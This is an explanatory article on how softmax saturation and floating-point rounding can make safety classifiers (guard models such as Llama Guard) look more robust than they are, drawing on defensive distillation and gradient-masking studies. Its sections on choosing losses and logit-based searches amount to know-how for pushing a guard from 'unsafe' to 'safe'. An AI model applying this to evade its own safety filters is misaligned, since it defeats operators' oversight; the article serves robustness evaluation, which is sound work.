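# Softmax saturation and safety classifiers: do probability-based robustness tests understate vulnerability?

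## What does a safety classifier output, and what does it mean to push it?

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as acceptable or unacceptable under a content policy. Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to block harmful requests before they reach the chatbot, harmful answers before they reach the user, or both. Many of these classifiers are large language models retrained to output a verdict instead of a reply, and are usually called guard models.

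Researchers test how easily someone could trick a safety classifier by deliberately altering its inputs and watching how its output changes. They can watch either the raw scores the classifier computes first, which have no upper or lower limit, or the probabilities between 0 and 1 that a function called softmax produces from those scores. Research on image classifiers has shown that this conversion can make a vulnerable classifier look robust. Whether it does the same for safety classifiers depends on what the tester measures.

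### One question through a guard model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that many later guards follow. The guard is a small language model from Meta, tuned on prompts and answers that an in-house team labelled by hand. In the paper's running example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. The same guard classifies both prompts and answers, and only the wording of its instructions changes.

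The guard receives one long piece of text. For Llama Guard 4, a later version, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes this text as a list of hazard categories (fourteen by default), followed by the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message and write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The text must omit the chatbot's answer when the guard is assessing the user's question, but it keeps the question as context when the guard is assessing the answer.

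The guard reads this text and computes a number for every token it could write next, a token being a word or a piece of one. That number is the logit, the raw score for one class before softmax. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard for Southeast Asian languages, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and so produces 152,064 logits at each position. Only two of them matter much for the verdict. Write u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe". Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

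p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Suppose the tiger question gets invented scores of u = 4 and s = 6, and the chatbot's answer gets invented scores of u = 7 and s = 4. Then p(unsafe) is about 0.12 for the question and about 0.95 for the answer.

The last step is to apply a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that computes this same two-token probability and flags the text if it reaches a threshold the operator chooses, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At all three settings, the tiger question passes and the answer is flagged. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes much the same procedure, which takes the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score and then applies a threshold. The threshold and the resulting error rates make up the classifier's operating point.

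Guards vary in this last step. SEALGuard has no explicit threshold and takes the most probable first token as its decision, which is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.5 when there are two candidate tokens. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) adds a small statistical classifier. It refuses a prompt when the unsafe probability reaches 0.43, sends it to review when no class gets more than 0.55, and otherwise lets it through. *PGuard* (2026) can score the text at every token, with separate thresholds for questions and answers. According to Wang and Li, Qwen3Guard returns only written labels, with no score to tune. The model still has to compute logits before it can write a label, but a user who sees only the label cannot access them.

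### Log-odds and margin

With two classes, softmax has a simpler form. Divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(u):

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s)))

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Its value depends only on the difference u − s, so adding 10 to both logits doesn't change the probability. Solving for the difference gives log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. The tiger question has log-odds of −2 and the answer has +3. Since the log-odds rise with the probability, a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, while 0.3 and 0.7 correspond to about −0.85 and +0.85.

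The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit. For the tiger question, it is 2. It is defined for any number of classes and reaches zero exactly where the predicted class changes. If the guard uses a threshold other than 0.5, its decision doesn't change where the margin is zero, so the relevant measure is the distance between the log-odds and the log-odds of the threshold.

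"The probability of unsafe" can mean two things. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a study of models that judge images and text together, applies softmax to the two label tokens alone and keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control. For *TWGuard*, a guard for Taiwanese usage, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) take the full-vocabulary probability of the token the guard outputs and subtract it from 1 if that token is "safe". Suppose that for the tiger question "safe" has a full-vocabulary probability of 0.85, "unsafe" has 0.115, and other tokens share the rest. The two-token score is 0.12, while Chu and colleagues' score is 0.15 because it counts the other tokens as unsafe. The ratio of the two label probabilities is the same in either version, so the log-odds of −2 can still be calculated if both probabilities were recorded.

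### Temperature and calibration

Temperature is a number that we divide all logits by before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the tiger question's log-odds go from −2 to −1, and its unsafe probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The predicted class doesn't change, because the larger logit is still larger after the division.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses temperature to correct calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right. The networks tested in the paper were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. For one 110-layer image classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points, and a single well-chosen temperature cut it to 1.3 without changing any of the classifier's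 answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) applies the same definition to guard models, using the two-token probability as the confidence.

Changing the temperature leaves the predicted class the same, but it can change the decision of a guard with a fixed threshold other than 0.5. At a temperature of 3, the tiger question scores 0.34, so a guard with a threshold of 0.3 now blocks it. An operator who recalibrates a guard therefore has to move the threshold as well.

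Calibration is also different from robustness. A calibrated guard's confidence matches its accuracy on average, over traffic similar to its test data, but the guard can still misclassify an input chosen to fool it.

### Searching for errors

Such an input, altered on purpose to make a classifier get it wrong, is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of handwritten digits by a limited amount and found that one network misread 89.4% of the results, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They traced the weakness to the way small changes add up when a score is a weighted sum of many input features. A tiny nudge to each feature, always toward the wrong answer, can change the score a lot.

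How a tester finds these nudges depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a test white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, black-box when the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs, and gray-box when access falls in between. Black-box tests can be score-based, where the attacker sees confidence scores or logits, or decision-based, where the attacker sees only the final label. Of these two, softmax matters only for score-based tests, because a decision-based attacker never sees its output.

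The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general test. The gradient is the direction and rate at which a score changes as the input changes. PGD runs as follows:

1. Fix the set of allowed changes, for example "no pixel may move by more than this much", and start from the original image or a random point inside the set.
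2. Compute the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, go back to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat many times, restart from other random points, and keep any input that the classifier gets wrong.

The search needs a loss because the verdict can't guide it. The verdict is constant on either side of the threshold and jumps between them, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Wang and Li write that their guard's decision has a non-zero derivative with respect to the logits, but that is true of the probability, not the decision. The tester must therefore choose a smooth substitute for the verdict, and many testers compute one from the softmax probabilities.

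Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the search. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, got 46% right against their strongest attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the measure by counting the inputs for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. The figure is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack might find more.

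Text is harder to perturb than images because it is discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. NIST lists this discreteness and the need to preserve meaning as main obstacles. Plain PGD therefore can't be applied directly to a guard's text input.

### Guard models and refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. This defence is easy to confuse with a guard, which is a separate model that monitors the chatbot. Liu and colleagues point out that the guard can still block a harmful answer after someone has got the chatbot to write it.

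The two also differ in what they output. A guard like Llama Guard gives its verdict in one token, and anyone with the weights can read that token's logit. A refusal is ordinary prose and can be partial. Chu and colleagues note that a chatbot can answer a sensitive request with a neutral account of several views, while most guards can only pass or block. They therefore labelled as unsafe only what a system should block outright, and left merely controversial content to the chatbot's own training.

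The usual measure for chatbots is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a wrong decision or a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever decides which answers count, whether a person, a simple search for certain phrases, or another model. It also says that most studies of such attacks equate safety with refusal, which researchers increasingly question. A tester can compare a guard model's label with the right one, but when a classifier judges a chatbot's answers, the measured success rate depends partly on that classifier's own threshold.

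### Three things "pushed" can mean

Suppose a simple classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of 1,000 input features. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, so their absolute values sum to 100. One input has log-odds of −4, well on the safe side of a threshold at 0. If a tester may change every feature by up to 0.03, then by Goodfellow and colleagues' addition argument, the worst change raises the log-odds by 0.03 × 100 = 3, from −4 to −1.

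The decision did not flip, so the input counts towards robust accuracy. A flip would take a change of 0.04 per feature, since 0.04 × 100 = 4, the starting distance to the threshold in log-odds. The score moved by 3 in log-odds, three quarters of the way to the threshold, or by 0.25 in probability, from 0.02 to 0.27.

A test that measures one of these quantities need not measure the others. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack can show that a flip exists within a given budget, but it reveals little about the smallest change that would cause one. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, the attack is designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example. The quantities also respond differently to the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit of the toy classifier by ten changes how far the score moves, but not the decision for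 any input at the 0.5 threshold or the change of input needed to flip it.

Softmax preserves the order of scores, so it cannot by itself create or prevent a flip, but it can mislead testers in two ways. A probability near 0 or 1 barely responds to changes in its logits (saturation), so a tester who measures changes in probability may record almost none even when the log-odds have moved most of the way to the threshold. A tester who counts only flips may miss some if the search for them follows those same flat probabilities and gets useless gradients (gradient masking). The question is whether either problem occurs in the tests that developers and auditors now run on guard models and on refusal, and whether it occurs on a large enough scale to make these systems look more robust than they are.

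## How can softmax hide a change in a score?

Both problems come from the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. When a guard is very confident in a verdict, its score lies on one of the flat ends, where a change in the score barely changes the probability. Computers make this worse because they keep a limited number of digits and may round away a tiny change in probability.

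### The slope of the sigmoid

Write x for the log-odds of "unsafe" and p for its probability, so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Differentiating gives the rate at which p changes as x changes:

dp/dx = exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The second step works because 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is p, and exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x)) is 1 − p. The slope is therefore the probability of one verdict times the probability of the other. It peaks at 0.25, when both probabilities are 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as either probability approaches zero.

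| Log-odds | p(unsafe) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

The slope at log-odds of 20 is about 120 million times smaller than at 0. The curve is symmetrical, so the slopes at −5, −10 and −20 are the same as at 5, 10 and 20.

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how the chatbot Llama-2 avoids a word that its instructions forbid, gives an example. When a probability goes from 99% to 99.9999%, it rises by just under 0.01, but the log-odds rise by about 9.2, from 4.6 to 13.8. The chance of the other outcome drops from one in a hundred to one in a million.

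Taking the logarithm of the probability makes changes in the score easier to detect only when the probability is near 0. Log p changes by 9.2 between 1% and 0.0001%, but by only 0.01 between 99% and 99.9999%, about the same as the plain probability. A tester who records log p(unsafe) can therefore detect score changes easily in texts that a guard confidently passes, but not in texts that it confidently blocks.

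Wang and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, raising one class's logit by c while the others stay fixed raises its log-odds by exactly c, whether its probability started at 1%, 50% or 99.9999%. The odds of a class are the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, so the change multiplies the numerator by exp(c) and leaves the denominator the same.

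Probability can still be the right scale for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how often a guard errs on ordinary traffic may not care much about the difference between 99% and 99.9999%, though that difference matters for judging how far the guard is from a different verdict.

### What rounding removes

A slope of 0.000000002 is small but not zero, so with exact arithmetic a tester could always recover the exact log-odds from the probability. But computers store most numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant binary digits and scales them by an exponent, as in scientific notation. The gap between one storable number and the next is therefore tiny near 0 and much wider near 1. In the common 32-bit format, a number can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but anything below about 10⁻⁷ disappears when the computer adds it to 1 (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen,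 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*).

The precision of a number format determines when a probability rounds to exactly 1. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the largest number it can store below 1 is 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996. The computer rounds to the nearest number it can store, so any probability within 1/512 of 1 (half that gap) becomes 1. A probability of 1 − 1/512 means odds of 511 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 511 is 6.24. The same calculation gives the limits for the other formats.

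| Format | Largest value below 1 | p(unsafe) becomes exactly 1 above log-odds of | Log-odds of the smallest positive p(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.996 | 6.2 | −92 |
| float16 | 0.9995 | 8.3 | −16.6 |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 | −103 |
| float64 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 37.4 | −744 |

The float16, float32 and float64 figures in the last column match those in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The bfloat16 figure follows from the same rule.

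Barron and colleagues put the limits slightly lower, at 5.5 for bfloat16, 16.6 for float32 and 36.7 for float64. Both sets of limits are correct, but theirs mark when 1 + exp(−x), the denominator of the sigmoid formula, rounds to 1. Storable numbers just above 1 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and this factor of two produces the difference of 0.69 in log-odds between the two sets. The lower limit applies when a program does the whole calculation in one format, and the limit in the table applies when it calculates in a finer format and then saves the result in a coarser one.

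Rounding can also hide changes in the score before the stored probability reaches 1. In bfloat16, every log-odds value between about 5.1 and 6.2 gives the same stored probability, 0.996.

The last two columns of the table are far from symmetrical, which matters if a test program saves only p(unsafe) in float32. A harmless text with log-odds of −40 gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which float32 can store. A harmful text with log-odds of +40 gets exactly 1, so the tester can't tell afterwards whether its log-odds were 18 or 80. Saving p(safe) too avoids this, because the tester can recover the log-odds from the smaller of the two probabilities.

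Saving p(safe) doesn't help if the scores are rounded to a fixed number of decimal places, as they might be in a log file or a web service. With four decimals, all probabilities with log-odds above 9.9 round to 1.0000, and all those with log-odds below −9.9 round to 0.0000.

### Images with a confidence of 1

*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) raised this problem for adversarial examples. Researchers at the time usually called an adversarial example strong if the classifier gave its wrong answer with high confidence, and weak if confidence was low. The paper argued that softmax confidence is a poor measure of strength, and supported this with two lemmas about softmax under limited precision.

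Lemma 2.1 describes the rounding effect. Once the largest probability has rounded to 1, raising its logit further changes nothing. The proof assumes a single smallest positive number and treats any probability within that distance of 1 as equal to 1. But floating-point steps are much coarser near 1 than near 0, so in float32 a probability rounds to 1 once it is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, long before the gap shrinks to the smallest storable positive number. The lemma's conclusion still holds, and in practice it applies sooner than the proof suggests. The proof also sets all the other probabilities to 0 at that point, but in floating point they can stay positive for much longer.

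According to Lemma 2.2, raising the top logit doesn't raise the top probability if the logit of another class with non-zero probability rises by more. This needs the extra condition that the remaining classes have almost no probability between them. For example, if three classes have logits of 3, 2.9 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.51. Raising its logit by 1 and the lowest logit by 1.1 increases that probability to 0.72, because the second class's logit stays at 2.9 and its probability falls.

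Softmax can give the same score to images with very different logits. Ozbulak and colleagues took a photograph of an arctic fox, which the image classifier ResNet-50 recognised with a confidence of 0.99, and altered it in three ways. The classifier labelled all three results "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine image in the validation set was about 52, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23.

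An altered picture of an apple showed the other effect. The search raised the logits of two wrong classes at once, and softmax split the probability between them, so confidence in the top class fell even though its logit rose. In a search of this kind, that confidence can stay only slightly above 0.5.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether a higher logit means a stronger adversarial example by measuring transfer, meaning whether an image made to fool one classifier also fools another. They started with 2,500 images that three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all recognised correctly, altered each image over 500 steps, and recorded the logit, the confidence and the transfer at every step. For images made with VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, the confidence reached 100% almost at once and stayed there, while the logits and the share of images that transferred kept rising. When the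 search targeted two classes, the confidence stayed at about 60% even though transfer was rising.

The experiment is good evidence that confidence can't distinguish an early step from a late one, but weaker evidence that logits measure strength. Ozbulak and colleagues dropped the 200 to 500 examples in each pairing that never transferred, so the final transfer rate had to be 100%. They also set no limit on how much an image could change, as long as the pixel values stayed valid. Later steps therefore had both higher logits and more heavily altered images, and the alteration alone might explain why more of them fooled a second classifier. They also warn that logits aren't sufficient either, since the average logit fell quickly when the search targeted several classes.

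*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, repeated the measurement with 1,000 adversarial examples and two standard attacks. Confidence reached 100% within a few steps, and the logits kept rising. The paper uses this in a defence that flags any image whose top logit is far above the normal range for its class. The threshold is the upper quartile of the logits for genuine images plus a multiple of the interquartile range. To avoid flagging any genuine image, that multiple had to be between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the dataset and classifier. The defence can only catch images pushed much further than needed to change the verdict, because an image will have ordinary logits if the attacker stops just after that point. The normal range also varied a lot between classes and between classifiers, so a logit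 of 30 may be normal for one class or classifier and extreme for another.

In these experiments the classifier was already wrong, and softmax hid how far past the boundary the image had gone. In a robustness test of a guard, the guard is usually right and very confident, and the tester wants to know how much closer to the boundary a change has moved the input. The softmax curve is just as flat there, so it can hide this movement too. The two-class trick matters little for a guard with two verdicts, because raising both logits equally brings the input no closer to a different verdict.

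### Which loss the search follows

Softmax can mislead the search for errors as well as hide a change from someone reading the score. Suppose a guard correctly labels a text "unsafe" with log-odds of 20, and a tester is looking for an alteration that would make the guard label it "safe". The tester can try to raise the loss −log p(unsafe), which penalises missing the correct label and is the usual choice in PGD, or lower the loss −log p(safe), which penalises missing the label the tester wants. With only two verdicts, moving away from "unsafe" means moving towards "safe", so the choice of loss might seem not to matter.

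It matters because the slopes are different. In terms of the log-odds x:

−log p(unsafe) = log(1 + exp(−x)), with slope −(1 − p)

−log p(safe) = log(1 + exp(x)), with slope p

At log-odds of 20, the slope of −log p(unsafe) is about −0.000000002, and the slope of −log p(safe) is 0.999999998. When the guard is this confident, −log p(safe) almost exactly equals the log-odds, so a search that lowers one effectively lowers the other. A search that follows −log p(unsafe) starts where that function is nearly flat.

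After a flip, the slopes reverse, so at log-odds of −20, −log p(unsafe) is steep and −log p(safe) is flat. Each loss is flat where the guard already gives the label in its formula a probability near 1. A tester who follows the plain probability p(unsafe) sees little change at either extreme, because its slope is p(1 − p), as in the table above. Yu and colleagues work out the same contrast between the two losses for classifiers with many classes, before and after an attack succeeds, though their experiments only cover attacks that push away from the correct class.

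The loss on "safe" needs to be programmed with some care. If a program computes p(safe) as 1 − p(unsafe) in float32, p(unsafe) rounds to 1 at log-odds of 20, so p(safe) comes out as 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and the search breaks down. A program that works directly from the logits avoids this problem and gets log p(safe) = −20.

PGD, in its most common form, can still work when the slope is tiny, because it uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. A component of −0.000000002 moves the search in the same direction as a component of −1. Flatness alone is a problem for methods whose steps are proportional to the gradient, but sign-based methods have trouble only once rounding turns the gradient into zero or noise.

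Barron and colleagues show where rounding removes part of the gradient for a guard with two verdicts. Standard software computes the gradient of −log p(unsafe) in two parts, one for each logit. The part for the "unsafe" logit is p(unsafe) − 1, which in float32 becomes exactly 0 above log-odds of 16.6. The part for the "safe" logit is p(safe), which the software computes directly as a small number, so it stays above 0 until the log-odds reach about 88. Between 16.6 and 88, the search can still use the gradient to raise the "safe" logit, but has no gradient for lowering the "unsafe" one. Replacing p(unsafe) − 1 with −exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the log-odds, fixes this by computing the same quantity without the subtraction.

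van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, have names for the two stages. They speak of absorption when a small number vanishes on being added to 1, and of underflow when the number is too small to store at all. Absorption removes the gradient for the winning logit only, while underflow can remove everything.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of voting machines, has an example of each. The researchers trained image classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a ballot was marked or blank, a two-class task like a guard's. They then worked through the last layer of one classifier by hand for two similar images. The first image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a difference of 36.6. Its losing class had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was not zero. The second had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a difference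 of 97.8. Its losing probability came out as 0, its winning probability as 1, and its whole gradient as 0. By the limits above, absorption affected both images, and the first had a nonzero gradient only through its losing logit.

The effect on measured robustness was large for some of these classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 with a refined version of PGD, once with the usual loss and once with a loss based on the difference between the logits. When each pixel could change by up to 16/255 of its range, robust accuracy was 64.7% with the usual loss and 0% with the logit-based loss. With the usual loss, robust accuracy was lower, at 16.8%, when the limit was only 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

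The effect isn't universal. In the same experiments, the two losses gave nearly identical results for a simple linear classifier and for CaiT, a vision transformer. A ResNet-20 trained on easier images kept a robust accuracy of 100% under the usual loss at every size of change, even when the attacker could replace the whole picture. The logit-based loss reduced this to 0% at the largest size, but it also found no errors at 8/255 and below, so the original figure was right for small changes. The failures came from the classifiers' very high confidence and the way the software handled it, not from a defence designed to hide their gradients. Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, produced a similar failure.

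van den Beemt and colleagues studied networks that seemed to become robust if their training went on long after they had learned the task. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for a million steps, and its robust accuracy against PGD rose late in training. When they shrank the logits before computing the loss, the attack succeeded far more often against the same network. Training and attacking in 64-bit precision made the late rise disappear altogether. The test with shrunken logits is the cleaner of the two, because it leaves the network alone and changes only the attack, whereas the switch to 64 bits also changed the training. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, 64-bit precision only postponed the rise, since the logits kept growing until they outran that format too. With the logits shrunk, the attack left this network almost no robust accuracy.

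Saturation inside a network can also make gradients useless. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined networks whose inner units were saturated as well as their outputs. More than 98% of the gradient components were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. Replacing the probability with a logit wouldn't help in these networks, because the gradient would still vanish before reaching the input.

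### A guard with log-odds of 20 − 4d

There is an obvious objection to all this. Softmax preserves the order of scores, so why should it matter which scale a tester uses?

Softmax doesn't hide a change in the verdict. For example, a toy guard might give a harmful prompt log-odds of 20 − 4d, where d is the size of a tester's change to the prompt, and block the prompt if the log-odds are above 0.

| d | Log-odds | p(unsafe) | Progress towards the flip, in log-odds | Progress towards the flip, in probability |
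|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.9999999 | 20% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.999994 | 40% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9997 | 60% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 80% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The verdict flips at d = 5 on either scale. But if the tester stops at d = 3, the probability has dropped by only 0.0003, which looks negligible, while the log-odds have moved 60% of the way to the threshold. Almost all of the drop in probability comes between d = 4 and d = 5.

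Both descriptions of d = 3 are accurate, and which is more useful depends on the question. If nobody can make a change larger than 3, the guard holds, and the probability gives a fair picture of what users will experience. If the tester stopped at 3 only because time ran out, the log-odds contain a warning that the probability doesn't. Extending the probability's slope at d = 0 in a straight line predicts a flip at a d of about 61 million. Doing the same with the log-odds predicts a flip at 5, which is exactly right here only because the toy guard is linear. A real guard's log-odds could level off before reaching 0, or fall faster than expected.

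Rounding makes the difference starker. In bfloat16, the toy guard's probability is exactly 1 until d reaches about 3.4. If the tester sees p(unsafe) to four decimals, it is displayed as 1.0000 until d reaches about 2.5. A tester without access to the gradient might try many small edits and keep any that lower the displayed score, but no edit would appear to lower it during the first half of the route.

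Ranking guards by how far their probabilities move can also put them in the wrong order of robustness. Another toy guard has log-odds of 8 − d. At d = 3 its probability has fallen by 0.006, about 19 times as much as the original guard's. By that measure the original guard looks more robust, but it flips at d = 5, while the new guard flips only at d = 8.

Log-odds rank these two guards correctly, since the original moved by 12 and the new one by 3, but they can also mislead. Multiplying all the new guard's logits by ten makes its log-odds 80 − 10d. It still flips at d = 8, but its log-odds now move by 30. Comparisons between guards should therefore measure each shift relative to the guard's starting distance from zero, where it flips. The original guard moved 60% of that distance and the new one 37.5%, regardless of how its logits are scaled.

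Rounding can also lower a threshold that is close to 1. Suppose an operator who wants very few false alarms blocks a text only if its probability is at least 0.999 (log-odds of 6.9). A text with log-odds of 6.5 has a probability of 0.9985 and should pass. But if the software stores probabilities in bfloat16, 0.9985 rounds to 1, and the guard blocks the text. The effective threshold is at log-odds of about 6.2, and choosing 0.9999 instead doesn't raise it.

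What saturation can affect therefore depends on what the tester reports and on how much the software rounds.

| What the tester reports | With exact arithmetic | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on a fixed set of inputs | Unaffected | Unaffected, except where a score rounds across or onto the threshold |
| Errors found by a search that follows the score | Can be too few, if steps shrink with the gradient | Can be too few for any method that needs a visible change in the score |
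| Size of the change in score | Looks small near 0 and 1 | Can be zero |
| Ranking of texts by score | Unaffected | Ties among the most confident scores |
| Ranking of guards by average change in probability | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

The first row covers many ordinary benchmarks, in which a tester runs a fixed list of prompts through a guard and counts the mistakes. Softmax can't significantly distort that count, but it can affect which prompts are on the list. If someone built the list by searching for prompts that lower a guard's score, and the search stalled on a flat stretch of the curve, the hardest prompts may be missing from it.

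## Why did some image classifiers look robust when they were not?

Softmax saturation once made a defence look successful. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed retraining an image classifier so that small changes to a picture would hardly affect its output. The paper's tests seemed to confirm that this worked. Within a year, two other researchers had shown that the apparent gain came mostly from how the tests used the classifier's scores. Several later defences also looked robust because a search for changes that would fool them had failed, but often for reasons unrelated to softmax.

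### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a network. A large network labels the training data with its probabilities, and a smaller network learns to reproduce them. These soft labels contain more information than the name of a class. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which reflects how alike the two digits look. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped that soft labels would make the second one less overconfident and its output smoother. Their procedure, defensive distillation, has four steps:

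1. Choose a high temperature T, such as 100, and train a first network on the ordinary labels, dividing its logits by T before softmax.
2. Run the training images through this network, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

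The last step, setting the temperature to 1, causes the saturation. During training, the probabilities depend on the logits divided by 100. To give the right digit a probability of 0.99 against a single rival, the network needs log-odds of 4.6 after the division, so it learns logits that are 460 apart. At temperature 1, the logits are no longer divided, and the rival's probability drops to about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as 0.

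Papernot and colleagues showed that a higher temperature shrinks every derivative of the output if the logits stay fixed, but training raises the logits to compensate. Their intuition, which they said needed further analysis, was that returning to a temperature of 1 wouldn't affect the network's sensitivity, since the weights and the order of the classes stay the same. Returning to 1 does leave the network's decisions unchanged, but it changes the gradients.

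The tests used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time by a large amount. Papernot and colleagues took 100 images each from the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 datasets and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes. An attempt failed if changing 112 input values did not produce the target class.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
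|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 88% to less than 1.5% at a temperature of 100.

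Two other measurements in the 2015 paper suggest saturation. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier. But they computed in 32-bit precision, which can barely store numbers that small, so many of these gradients were probably rounded to zero. They also averaged the network's confidence over the test set, counting each wrong answer as zero. At a temperature of 20, this average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence in its correct answers averaged about 99.6%.

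### The same networks under a different attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defence for MNIST and measured the logits. The absolute values of a network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it, about 83 times as much. The standard deviation with distillation was 457, so some images saturated the softmax far more than others.

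They also learned from Papernot and colleagues that the defence had been tested with a modified attack. The original attack used the gradients of the logits, but the version run on distilled networks used the gradients of the softmax probabilities, which had mostly vanished.

Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by the training temperature before softmax, in the attack only. They also simplified the formula for choosing pixels and let the attack pick one pixel at a time instead of two. Against distilled networks, the new version produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that distillation weakens a network, but it does show that distillation provided little of the protection the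 first tests had suggested.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced attacks that work on the logits directly. These attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether they had to limit the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any pixel, or the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Distillation did raise the average Euclidean change needed to reach a randomly chosen target class, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes this as almost no added value. Although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image would still shift each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

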